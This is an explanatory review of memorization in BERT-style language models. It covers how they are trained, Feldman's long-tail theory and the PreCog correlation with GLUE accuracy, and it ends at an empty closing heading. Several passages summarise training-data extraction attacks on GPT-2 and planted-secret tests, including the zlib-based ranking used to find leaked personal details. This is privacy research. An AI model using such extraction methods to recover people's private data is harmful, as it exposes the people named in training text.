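# Memorization in BERT-Style Language Models: Privacy Risk and Downstream Performance

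## What BERT-style models learn and what counts as memorization

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context. It learns these probabilities from a large collection of text, and some of that text can be recovered from the trained network, occasionally word for word. Researchers call this memorization. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known *masked language model*. The training software hides words at random, and the network learns to restore them from the words on both sides. GPT models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict each word only from the words before it.

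Training text may contain private details, and a model that retains them can disclose them. This retention may also partly explain why these models do well on the tasks people later adapt them for, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Whether the memorization that exposes private details also improves performance depends on what counts as memorization, and therefore on how BERT learns.

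### How BERT learns from text

BERT's first and longest training stage, *pre-training*, uses unlabelled text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and split them into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. In each stretch of text, the software selects 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The network is trained to predict the original token at every selected position.

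In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy", the last word is selected for prediction. The network usually receives "my dog is" followed by a mask, but sometimes it receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. It must predict "hairy" in every case. Training mixes these inputs because the mask token never appears in the later tasks. Since the network isn't told which visible words are genuine, it has to form a useful representation of every word, not only the masked ones. Random replacement affects only 1.5% of all tokens, too few to noticeably harm the model.

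Write $M$ for the selected positions, $x_i$ for the original token at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}$ for the altered text. Training then lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network, with parameters $\theta$, gives to a token. The loss falls when the network gives more probability to the right word. It falls in the same way whether that probability comes from a general pattern of English or from a trace of this one sentence, so the objective itself neither rewards nor penalizes memorization as such.

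In its second pre-training task, BERT predicts whether one passage follows another in the source or comes from elsewhere in the corpus. Training made about 40 passes over the corpus. With 15% of tokens chosen as prediction targets in each pass, an average token was a target about six times and context for other words the rest of the time. The two standard versions have 110 million and 340 million parameters.

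### Fine-tuning and the GLUE tasks

*Fine-tuning* adapts the pre-trained network to one task with a smaller set of labelled examples. Every BERT input begins with a special classification token, and the network's final vector for that token represents the whole input. Devlin and colleagues multiply this vector by a new matrix with one row per label and turn the results into probabilities. For a two-label task on the smaller BERT, the matrix has 1,536 weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts all 110 million pre-trained parameters. Tasks that label individual words, such as finding names, use each word's vector instead.

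Most of the studies of memorization and performance in BERT test models on GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled from existing datasets in *GLUE* (2018). In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive. In MRPC and QQP, it judges whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing, and in STS-B, it rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. In MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. In QNLI, it decides whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question, and in WNLI, what a pronoun refers to. The training sets range from 634 examples (WNLI) to 393,000 (MNLI). The larger BERT model scored 80.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model.

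In the GLUE benchmark, the sentences in QNLI and some of those in RTE come from Wikipedia. BERT's pre-training text included English Wikipedia, so BERT may have trained on some of the test sentences, though without their labels. In WNLI, another GLUE task, some development examples by accident share a sentence with a training example but have the opposite label. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that memorizes the training set gets these examples wrong.

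### Encoders and text generators today

BERT is an *encoder*, a model that turns text into representations rather than writing new text. Encoders remain in wide use. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports that production systems rely heavily on them to classify documents, find names, re-rank search results and compute the numerical summaries that retrieval systems use to look up text for chatbots. According to *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), BERT had more than 68 million downloads a month in December 2024. The training objective is one reason encoders remain popular. In *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which compared paired models, masked training gave better results than next-word training on classification and retrieval, but worse results on generation.

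Some newer text generators are also trained with the masked objective. A *masked diffusion language model* starts from a sequence made up entirely of masks, fills them in, keeps a few of its predictions and repeats until no mask is left. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that these models are trained like BERT, with one main change: the share of masked tokens, $t$, varies at random between 0 and 1 instead of staying at 15%, and the loss is weighted by $1/t$. BERT itself predicts poorly without visible context. When Amador Díaz López (2026) masked whole passages in *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, BERT recovered 1.9% of the tokens and mostly repeated itself. Current masked diffusion models include LLaDA, with up to 100 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion. Google's Gemma Diffusion belongs to a related family that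 uses random words instead of masks.

### Where the two positions come from

The privacy concern goes back to an experiment in *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The researchers added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small autoregressive network on the text to predict the next character. The network had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole dataset, and they stopped training when error on held-out text was lowest. Given the sentence's opening words and the digits "078-", the network still completed the number.

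Carlini and colleagues call this *unintended memorization*, which they define as the retention of training data that is irrelevant to the task and does not improve accuracy. The definition suits a random number well, but it assumes that the memorized data is useless, so an experiment of this kind cannot show whether useful memories leak too.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then attacked OpenAI's GPT-2, a real model with no planted secret, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 passages, picked out 1,800 suspicious ones, and checked them against the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. They confirmed 604 as training text. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private persons. GPT-2's average loss on its training text was only about 10% below its loss on new text, which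 shows that a model can leak particular passages without overfitting in the usual sense. Both attacked models are autoregressive, meaning they write text from left to right. BERT does not, so neither result carries over to it without separate tests.

Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and Zanzotto (2023), in *PreCog*, cite the same phone numbers and usernames that attackers recovered from GPT models, but propose that the ability to memorize may play "a crucial role" in how well pre-trained models do on downstream tasks. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that a model that discards everything infrequent will fail on tasks with few labelled examples. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describe memorization as both a necessity and a liability.

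These studies examined different kinds of memorization. Carlini and colleagues looked for strings, Ranaldi and colleagues for traces of pre-training text, and Tänzer and colleagues for the effect of single labelled examples. A finding about one kind does not automatically hold for another.

### Four meanings of memorization

A model shows *verbatim memorization* when it can reproduce a training passage word for word. The usual test gives the model the opening of the passage and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if it is the model's most probable continuation of some opening. They also count the training documents that contain the string, because a phone number from a single web page is more worrying than a software licence that appears on thousands of pages. With a masked model, a tester can hide any part of the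 passage, not only the end. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the definition to arbitrary mask patterns in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*.

*Label memorization* concerns labelled examples. A model has memorized a label if it predicts that label correctly only because the example was in its training data. Li and colleagues give the formula, which comes from the theorist Vitaly Feldman. For a training procedure $A$, a training set $D$ and an example $x$ with label $y$,

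$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, (x,y)) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x) = y] \; - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus (x,y))}[f(x) = y].$$

The first term is the probability that a model $f$ predicts the example's label correctly after training on the full training set. The second is the same probability when the example is left out. A score near 1 means the model needs to train on the example to get its label right, and a score near 0 means that including the example makes little difference.

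*Factual recall* is a model's ability to state a fact from its parameters, in any wording, without being given a source text. For example, GPT-2 continued a San Francisco street address with a correct zip code for the city. *Membership* is a property of the dataset, not the model, and means that a text was in the training data. *Membership inference* is the attempt to determine whether a text was in that data, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to it.

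A text can be a member of the training data without the model memorizing it. Suppose that a hospital pre-trains a masked language model on its notes, and that one note reads "Ilse Corrigan, a beekeeper from Port Hale, caught brucellosis in 2016." That sentence is a member even if training leaves no usable trace of it. If the disease is masked, the model might predict "pneumonia" instead of "brucellosis". Membership alone can still do harm. If the hospital took its notes only from an infectious-disease ward, anyone who establishes that Corrigan's note was in the training data learns something about her health.

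If the model restores "brucellosis" in the exact sentence but predicts "cancer" when the prompt is "The illness that Corrigan had was" and a mask, it shows verbatim memorization without factual recall. The reverse can also happen. If the sentence is removed before training but a discharge letter and an insurance claim that mention the diagnosis remain, the model may predict the disease under any phrasing, and the disclosure is just as bad for Corrigan.

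The hospital then fine-tunes the model to flag notes about infections, using a labelled set that includes the sentence, marked "infection". If 95 of 100 models trained with the example label it correctly, and 30 of 100 trained without it do, the label memorization score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. If the models trained without the example also reached 95, because they had learned from other notes that brucellosis is an infection, the score would be zero. Whatever the score, the classifier can output only "infection" or "no infection", so it cannot output Corrigan's name.

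Experiments on real models support at least one of these separations. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained autoregressive models on articles about made-up events and then tested them with questions about those events. When the fiction filled half or all of each training batch, the models began reproducing it without any observable period of generalization, so the researchers cut its share to 5%. Accuracy on the questions improved least after training on bare lists of the facts, and more after training on varied documents. The researchers concede that some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the style of the fiction rather than knowledge of single facts. Still, the conditions that favour exact copying do not seem to be those that favour factual recall.

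### Why a low loss is not proof

A model may give a sentence a low loss because it has memorized the sentence or because the sentence is easy to predict, as much text is. A low loss alone is therefore not enough to show memorization. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues compare "Mary had a little lamb" with "correct horse battery staple". Any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to the nursery rhyme, even if its training data included the unrelated words but not the rhyme.

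A model's confidence in a text can be a poor sign that it has memorized the text. When Carlini and colleagues ranked ordinary GPT-2 samples by the model's confidence, only 9 of the 100 they inspected were memorized. Many of the others just repeated a phrase such as "I love you." The count rose to 59 when they instead favored samples that GPT-2 predicted well but that zlib, a general-purpose file compressor, compressed poorly.

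The same caution applies to BERT. Amador Díaz López masked 15% of the tokens in passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found that unmodified BERT restored 61% of the masked tokens. BERT's pre-training text included Wikipedia, so this figure reflects grammar, general knowledge and possibly memory of those articles, in unknown proportions. Even a correct guess at a sensitive word may not come from memorization. If the note had said that Corrigan fell ill after drinking raw milk, a model with some medical knowledge could have guessed brucellosis without having been trained on her records.

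What separates the two is a comparison with models that never had the text. Zhang and colleagues call the difference *counterfactual memorization*. As *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) states it,

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[L(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}[L(A(S'), x)],$$

where $L$ measures accuracy on the text $x$ (it is not the loss), and $S$ and $S'$ are random portions of the training data with and without $x$. It is Feldman's idea with the hidden or next word in the place of the label. If models trained with Corrigan's note restore the disease 40% of the time and models trained without it 2% of the time, the score is 0.38. For the word "in" before "2016" both rates would be near 100% and the score near zero. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025)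 proposes a stricter standard, *contextual memorization*, which counts only recall beyond the best that training without the string could achieve.

Such comparisons take a lot of computation, because the definition calls for many training runs and one pre-training run of the larger BERT took four days on 64 of Google's specialized chips. Testing for a random string planted in the training data takes less. In one test the secret was "The random number is 281265017", and the trained network assigned it about 15 times the probability of the next most likely number in the same format. Nothing in English favours one nine-digit number over another, so the gap must come from training on the string. But the method works only for text planted in advance, so it doesn't directly measure memorization of the ordinary sentences that downstream tasks rely on.

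### Memory of pre-training text and memory of fine-tuning examples

BERT is trained in two stages and retains different kinds of information from each. In pre-training, it makes some 40 passes over billions of words and learns only to predict missing words. In fine-tuning, it learns to predict labels. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned it on GLUE, excluding WNLI, with three passes over training sets of about 2,500 to 392,000 examples. Label memorization in Feldman's sense therefore occurs in fine-tuning, and verbatim memorization occurs mainly in pre-training.

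The people at risk may differ too. A hospital that fine-tunes the public BERT on its own notes uses its patients' records only in the second stage. The resulting classifier returns labels, but an outsider may still be able to infer that a given note was in the labelled set. A hospital that pre-trains on its notes and releases the model with its word-predicting layer intact lets outsiders ask it directly for missing words.

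The possible benefits of memorization also differ between fine-tuning and pre-training data. Benchmarks aim to keep training and test examples separate, so memorizing a fine-tuning example can help only with test examples that resemble it. Pre-training text is not separated from the test set in this way and may contain the test sentence itself, as with the Wikipedia sentences in QNLI. Memorizing such a sentence might help the model represent it better, but it would not supply the answer, because the labels were not part of Wikipedia. The model can recall the answer only if the pre-training text includes the label next to the sentence, for instance because someone posted the benchmark online.

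## Theory: when accurate learning requires memorizing rare examples

Memorizing a fine-tuning example can help only with test examples that resemble it. This benefit counts for little in standard machine learning theory. Under that theory, a model should be simple enough to ignore outliers and wrong labels, because fitting them makes it more complex without improving its predictions on other examples. But in practice, neural networks typically fit 95 to 100% of their training examples, even on tasks where they get only 50 to 80% of test examples right. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gave the first theoretical explanation of why fitting nearly all the training data may be the most accurate strategy.

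Feldman's label memorization score measures how much training on an example raises the probability that the model predicts its label correctly. A label counts as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. The average score equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. A model with 98% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.23, so it must have memorized many labels.

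### Rare types and single examples

Feldman models data as a mixture of many *subpopulations*, or types. A type might be one bird species photographed from one angle, or one disease described in one way in hospital notes. All examples of a type have the same label. Some types are much more frequent than others. Feldman's model assigns each type a frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies. The training procedure may have this list, but it has no advance information about which types are frequent.

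The theory applies when these frequencies are *long-tailed*, meaning that many types are individually rare but together make up a large share of the data. In a Zipf distribution, the standard example, the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. A training set drawn from such a mixture contains some types exactly once. Feldman calls the only example of such a type a *singleton*. If a model cannot infer a singleton's label from the rest of the data, it can label that example correctly only by memorizing it.

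Whether memorizing the label of a type seen only once is worthwhile depends on how often that type will turn up again, and a single example reveals little about this. In one of Feldman's illustrations, the training set has 10,000 examples. Half of the data comes from 5,000 types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half comes from 50 million types, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. About 1,840 types from the first group and 5,000 from the second will then appear exactly once in the training set. Memorizing the 1,840 labels prepares the model for 18% of future data, while memorizing the other 5,000 prepares it for 0.005%. But the two groups cannot be distinguished during training, since each of the 6,840 is a single example of an unfamiliar type, so the model can only secure the 18% by memorizing all of the labels.

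### The bound on excess error

Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to fit singletons. In its simplest form,

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} \;+\; \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\,u_1(A)\,].$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(A)$ is the expected error of training procedure $A$ on new data, and $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any procedure could reach with the same number of training examples. The number of singletons that the trained model still gets wrong is $u_1(A)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over possible datasets. The remaining factor, $\tau_1$, is the expected frequency of a type that appeared exactly once in the training set:

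$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen type. The chance that a type of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so the formula averages the possible frequencies with those chances as weights. The full theorem adds similar terms for types that appear twice, three times and so on.

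The proof splits the error by type. No procedure can do better than its best guess on types missing from the training set, so those errors are already part of $\mathrm{opt}$. The training set contains the correct label for every other type, so errors on those types are avoidable. Each avoidable error adds the type's frequency to the total error, and for a singleton that frequency is $\tau_1$ on average.

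Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital fine-tunes a classifier on 10,000 labelled notes, 200 of which are the only notes of their type. If these types have an average frequency of 1 in 10,000, getting all 200 wrong raises the error rate by 200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, which is the most they can add. If the model guesses between two equally likely labels, it gets half of them right, and the error rate rises by 1 point. If it can infer 180 of the 200 labels from the other notes, the rise is only 0.2 points.

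Feldman's figures are larger. For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on singletons is wrong on them 90% of the time, which adds about 7 percentage points to the lowest achievable error of 15%. With two labels, guessing adds about 4 points to a lowest achievable error of 8.5%.

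The error added by not memorizing singletons depends on types whose frequency is close to $1/n$. If every type is either common enough to appear many times or rarer than $1/(2n^2)$, ignoring all the singletons adds at most $1/n$ to the error, however many there are. A long tail made up only of these extremely rare types therefore gives no reason to memorize.

The argument holds even when some labels are wrong, as long as a singleton's observed label is more likely to be right than any other label. The accuracy lost by not fitting the singleton is proportional to that margin, so label noise reduces it. When a mislabelled example belongs to a type with many correctly labelled examples, the model can learn the right label from the others, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm.

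Applying the theory of abstract types to real text requires assuming that a model that learns the correct answer for a training sentence also tends to give that answer for other sentences of the same type. Otherwise, learning that answer would not help with new sentences, which rarely repeat a training sentence exactly. Feldman proves that certain linear classifiers behave this way when types are sufficiently distinct, and argues that neural networks probably do too.

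Li and colleagues object that this theory treats valid rare examples and noise alike, although the two affect fairness, robustness and privacy differently. The theorem still stands, because it assumes that the training procedure cannot tell them apart, but the objection raises doubt about how often that assumption holds. A procedure with a reliable sign that an example is noise could skip it without losing accuracy.

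The theorem also implies that any method that limits memorization, including differential privacy, lowers accuracy on long-tailed data, and lowers it more for small groups. Feldman considers a ten-label task with 5,000 types, where a method keeps every memorization score at or below 0.5. This limit lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. If the two datasets come from two groups of patients in one hospital system, the same limit lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group.

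### Feldman and Zhang's image experiments

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on labelled images. They estimated each image's memorization score by comparing networks that had trained on the image with networks that had not, because computing the scores directly would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 4,000 on each of two smaller collections, CIFAR-100 (100 categories of small photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

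About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorized images included outliers and mislabeled images as well as useful rare cases.

The theory also predicts that memorizing individual images should improve accuracy on particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same category in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, but only 35 in MNIST, where the images vary little and each digit has many examples. The ImageNet pairs included 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those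 were each paired with only one training image.

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Nearly all the benefit of memorizing the removed images therefore went to the few test images that resembled them. Some of this benefit came from flaws in the datasets. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had smaller effects, and most of these showed similar but separate subjects.

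Typical images may still matter more than memorized ones. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) ranked ImageNet images by an approximate measure of how much training on each image affects the model's prediction for that image. Removing the lowest-ranked images hurt accuracy more than removing the highest-ranked. The measure and the comparison differ from Feldman and Zhang's, so the result does not refute theirs, but it is evidence against treating memorized examples as the most valuable part of a training set. Both studies used images, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extends the test to language tasks.

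Feldman and Zhang also checked where in the network memorization happens. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its final layer, and retrained only that layer on random portions of the data. Only 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization was therefore already in the earlier layers. If BERT behaves similarly, discarding the classification layer after fine-tuning would not remove the memorized labels.

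### Tasks that require irrelevant details

A memorized label is only a small part of an example. In the hospital's classifier, it amounts to "infection" or "no infection". Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, asked whether accuracy can also require a model to retain the rest of the example. They measured retention as

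$$I(X; M \mid P) = H(X \mid P) - H(X \mid M, P),$$

where $X$ is the training set, $M$ is the trained model, $P$ is the true distribution of the data and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The quantity $I$ is what the model reveals about its particular training set to someone who already knows everything about the kind of data it came from. General knowledge, such as the grammar of English, does not count.

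Brown and colleagues proved that, for some tasks with $n$ training examples of $d$ bits each, every training procedure with close to the lowest achievable error must retain a fixed fraction of all $nd$ bits. The result holds for any type of model and is much stronger than Feldman's, which concerns only labels.

One of their tasks is a simplified form of language modelling. Each type has its own reference string of random bits. A training example consists of the type's number and the string up to a random point, with the next bit as the label. Noise flips some of the bits. At test time, the model receives a string up to another random point and must predict the next bit.

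Suppose the only training example of type 7 shows the bits 10110, with a 1 as the label. A test question may give the first two bits and require the third, or give the first four and require the fifth. Any bit could be tested, so the model needs all six. If noise flipped the third bit, the model has to retain the wrong value too, since nothing marks it as an error. As a learning procedure approaches the lowest possible error, it has to encode almost everything about its singletons, the examples that are the only ones of their type. When there are as many equally frequent types as training examples, singletons make up about 37% of the training set.

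In a second task, each type fixes a few bits of a long string and leaves the rest random, and the model must identify the type. A training procedure cannot distinguish the fixed bits from the random ones using one example, so it has to retain many irrelevant bits. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data of this kind. Attacks using only the classifiers' outputs recovered an average of over 97% of the singletons' bits. The theorem itself shows that the information is in the model, but not that an attacker could extract it with a realistic amount of computation.

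More data reduces the need to retain details. With enough examples per type, singletons disappear, and for some of these tasks a far smaller model would then do as well. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how quickly this need falls. When the examples of a type scatter around a central point in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the information a model must retain falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so ten examples instead of one reduce it about tenfold. In the task with fixed and random bits, each extra example cuts it to about a quarter. The extra examples must be new, so BERT's 40 passes over the same corpus do not count.

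### Combining memorized features

In Feldman's theory, a memorized example helps only with later examples of the same type. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) showed that memorization can also help with new combinations of features. In the paper's mathematical model, each example contains a few features, some common and some rare, and the correct output is the sum of their weights. Suppose a training example contains two common features with known weights of 2 and 3 and a rare feature that appears nowhere else, and that the correct output is 9. The rare feature's weight must then be 4. A model that fits this example exactly can use that weight in any later combination, including one with another rare feature that never appeared alongside the first in training. If the outputs are noisy, the error grows with the noise and the number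 of rare features in the combination.

The researchers also tested neural networks that had to add up the values of three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once in the training data. The test examples paired two of these characters, a combination absent from training. Three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18 when they fitted the training data almost perfectly. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorization, raised their losses to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth network, which mixed the three images from its first layer, had a loss of about 23 with or without weight decay.

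Memorization therefore helped with new combinations only in networks built to keep the parts separate. Strong weight decay changes more than memorization, so the comparison does not fully isolate memorization's effect. The networks were also small, and the test reused the character images from training. Zhou and colleagues add that memorization can harm performance on new combinations when a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to occur alongside an unrelated one. They did not test language models, so it remains unknown whether BERT combines facts from separate rare sentences in this way.

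### How far the theory reaches into pre-training

Feldman's bound applies most directly to fine-tuning, where every example has a label. Pre-training can weaken the bound even there, because a model that already associates brucellosis with infection can predict the label of Ilse Corrigan's note without memorizing it.

Pre-training text has no conventional labels, but the hidden word can serve as one. Feldman and colleagues make this argument for models that predict the next word, which are in effect classifiers with one label per vocabulary entry. Similar contexts form clusters, many of which are rare, so the model may have only one example to learn from. The same reasoning applies to BERT, which chooses among 30,000 tokens for each masked position. If "brucellosis" is the hidden word in Corrigan's sentence and nothing else in the corpus helps predict it, a model may have to memorize it to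 get close to the lowest possible error on hidden words.

This falls well short of verbatim memorization. The bound concerns predicting one missing word from the rest of the sentence, and does not require a model to reproduce the sentence from its first few words or with no prompt. Brown and colleagues' theorem comes closer because it covers whole examples. But they proved it for strings that a model reads from left to right, and they assumed that types are independent, which they acknowledge is a major simplification for natural language. A similar argument may hold for masked text, where the model also cannot anticipate which position it will have to fill. The conclusion may also depend on the form in which the model is released. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) reports, in a review of related results, that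 some memorization that is unavoidable in a model's original form disappears after a suitable randomized compression.

The theory is weakest when used to justify retaining secrets. A random social security number is useless for predicting new text, so memorizing it is justified only if the training procedure cannot distinguish it from useful rare material. Numbers in a standard format are easy to recognize, and removing them before training barely reduces accuracy. A rare diagnosis is harder to deal with, because the same words may be both private and medically informative.

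Repeated text falls outside the theory too. Models often reproduce text such as a software licence that appears thousands of times in the training data, which is not a singleton. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied the Pythia family of autoregressive models and separated *recitation*, the memorization of duplicated sequences, from *recollection*, the memorization of rare ones. Recited sequences need more repetitions because training on other text tends to erase them. Only recollection resembles what Feldman describes. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the training documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. One sequence of Japanese words was the third most memorized of 260,000 training samples, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single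 token. This matches the theory's prediction about which text models memorize, but does not show that memorizing it improved accuracy.

All these bounds measure error on the task a model trains on. For BERT's pre-training, that task is predicting hidden words, and no theorem here connects it to accuracy on GLUE. The nearest evidence again comes from images. In *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024), researchers pre-trained image encoders without labels, removed either the most memorized images or random ones from the pre-training data, and compared the resulting encoders on later tasks. Removing the memorized images hurt performance more in image classification and in estimating depth from photographs. One of the encoders had learned by filling in hidden patches of images, much as BERT fills in hidden words.

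## Do models do better on text they have seen? Observational studies

Researchers can test whether BERT's accuracy on GLUE rises with its ability to predict hidden words, though no theorem links the two. Ranaldi and colleagues tested this using PreCog, a measure of how well pre-trained BERT can restore the words of a sentence. They compared how often fine-tuned BERT correctly classifies sentences with different PreCog scores. In a companion study, the same group tested BERT on text from the dark web, which it had almost certainly never seen. Neither study controlled BERT's original pre-training data, so the researchers had to infer which sentences it had seen.

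### How PreCog scores a sentence

To score a sentence, a program masks the first token, leaves the rest visible and records BERT's 100 most probable guesses for the gap. It then puts the first token back, masks the second, and continues to the end. The score is the share of positions at which the original token is among the 100 guesses. For a sentence $x$ with $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PreCog}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \delta\big(x_i \in \mathrm{BERT}_{100}(\hat{x}_i)\big),$$

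where $\hat{x}_i$ is the sentence with token $x_i$ masked, $\mathrm{BERT}_{100}$ is the set of 100 guesses, and $\delta$ is 1 if the original token is in that set and 0 if it is not. Multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100.

Take the sentence "The beekeeper caught brucellosis in June", and treat each word as one token. If BERT's guesses include "the", "caught", "in" and "June" at the right positions, but not "beekeeper" or "brucellosis", the score is 4/6, or 67. If they also included "brucellosis", even as the 90th guess, the score would be 5/6, or 83.

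BERT might rank "brucellosis" 90th just because it has learned the names of many diseases that people catch. PreCog is therefore much looser than a test of verbatim memorization, which would require the exact word to be the top prediction. Rare words can also score well because BERT's vocabulary splits many of them into pieces, and masking one piece leaves the others visible as clues.

### PreCog scores and accuracy on GLUE

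Ranaldi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the GLUE tasks and compared PreCog with two simpler measures, example length and vocabulary coverage (the share of an example's words that appear in BERT's vocabulary). They pooled the test examples from all tasks, sorted them by each measure into five bins of 20 points, and correlated the measure with BERT's accuracy across the bins. The correlation was 0.974 for PreCog (p = 0.005), 0.901 for vocabulary coverage (p = 0.037) and −0.592 for length (p = 0.292, too weak to distinguish from chance with five bins).

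They also split each task's examples at a score of 80. The table's last two columns, calculated from their figures, give the accuracy gap in percentage points between high-scoring and low-scoring examples, first for PreCog and then for vocabulary coverage.

| Task | Examples with PreCog above 80 | Accuracy | Examples at 80 or below | Accuracy | PreCog gap | Vocabulary gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
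| CoLA | 577 | 0.951 | 368 | 0.870 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| MNLI | 3,508 | 0.759 | 5,635 | 0.690 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| MRPC | 376 | 0.867 | 1,273 | 0.787 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| QNLI | 1,769 | 0.832 | 3,446 | 0.796 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| QQP | 12,810 | 0.840 | 23,908 | 0.812 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| RTE | 46 | 0.652 | 222 | 0.644 | 0.8 | 16.7 |
| SST-2 | 333 | 0.970 | 473 | 0.918 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| WNLI | 39 | 0.590 | 30 | 0.533 | 5.7 | 21.5 |

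BERT was more accurate on high-scoring examples in all eight tasks, but the differences are modest. Across all the examples in the table, accuracy was about 83% on those scoring above 80 and 79% on the rest. Two thirds of these examples come from QQP, so it dominates any pooled result. RTE has only 46 high-scoring examples, and one more correct answer among them would raise their accuracy by 2.2 points, which is more than the entire gap between RTE's high- and low-scoring examples.

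The correlation of 0.974 makes the relationship look much tighter because it is calculated from five averages rather than some 55,000 separate examples, and averaging over thousands of examples removes most of the variation between them. If each example is counted only as above or below 80 and as right or wrong, the correlation in the table is about 0.05. This simplification discards detail, so the full scores may do somewhat better. Still, PreCog appears to be a weak guide to whether BERT will classify a particular sentence correctly, which limits its use as a measure of confidence, an application that Ranaldi and colleagues propose.

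With only five bins, the correlation itself is also uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval around 0.974 runs from roughly 0.65 to almost 1, which includes the 0.901 for vocabulary coverage. Within individual tasks, PreCog separates easy from hard examples better than vocabulary coverage in five tasks and worse in MNLI, RTE and WNLI. PreCog has the practical advantage of dividing the examples more evenly, since few sentences have very low vocabulary coverage.

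### Does the correlation come from memorization?

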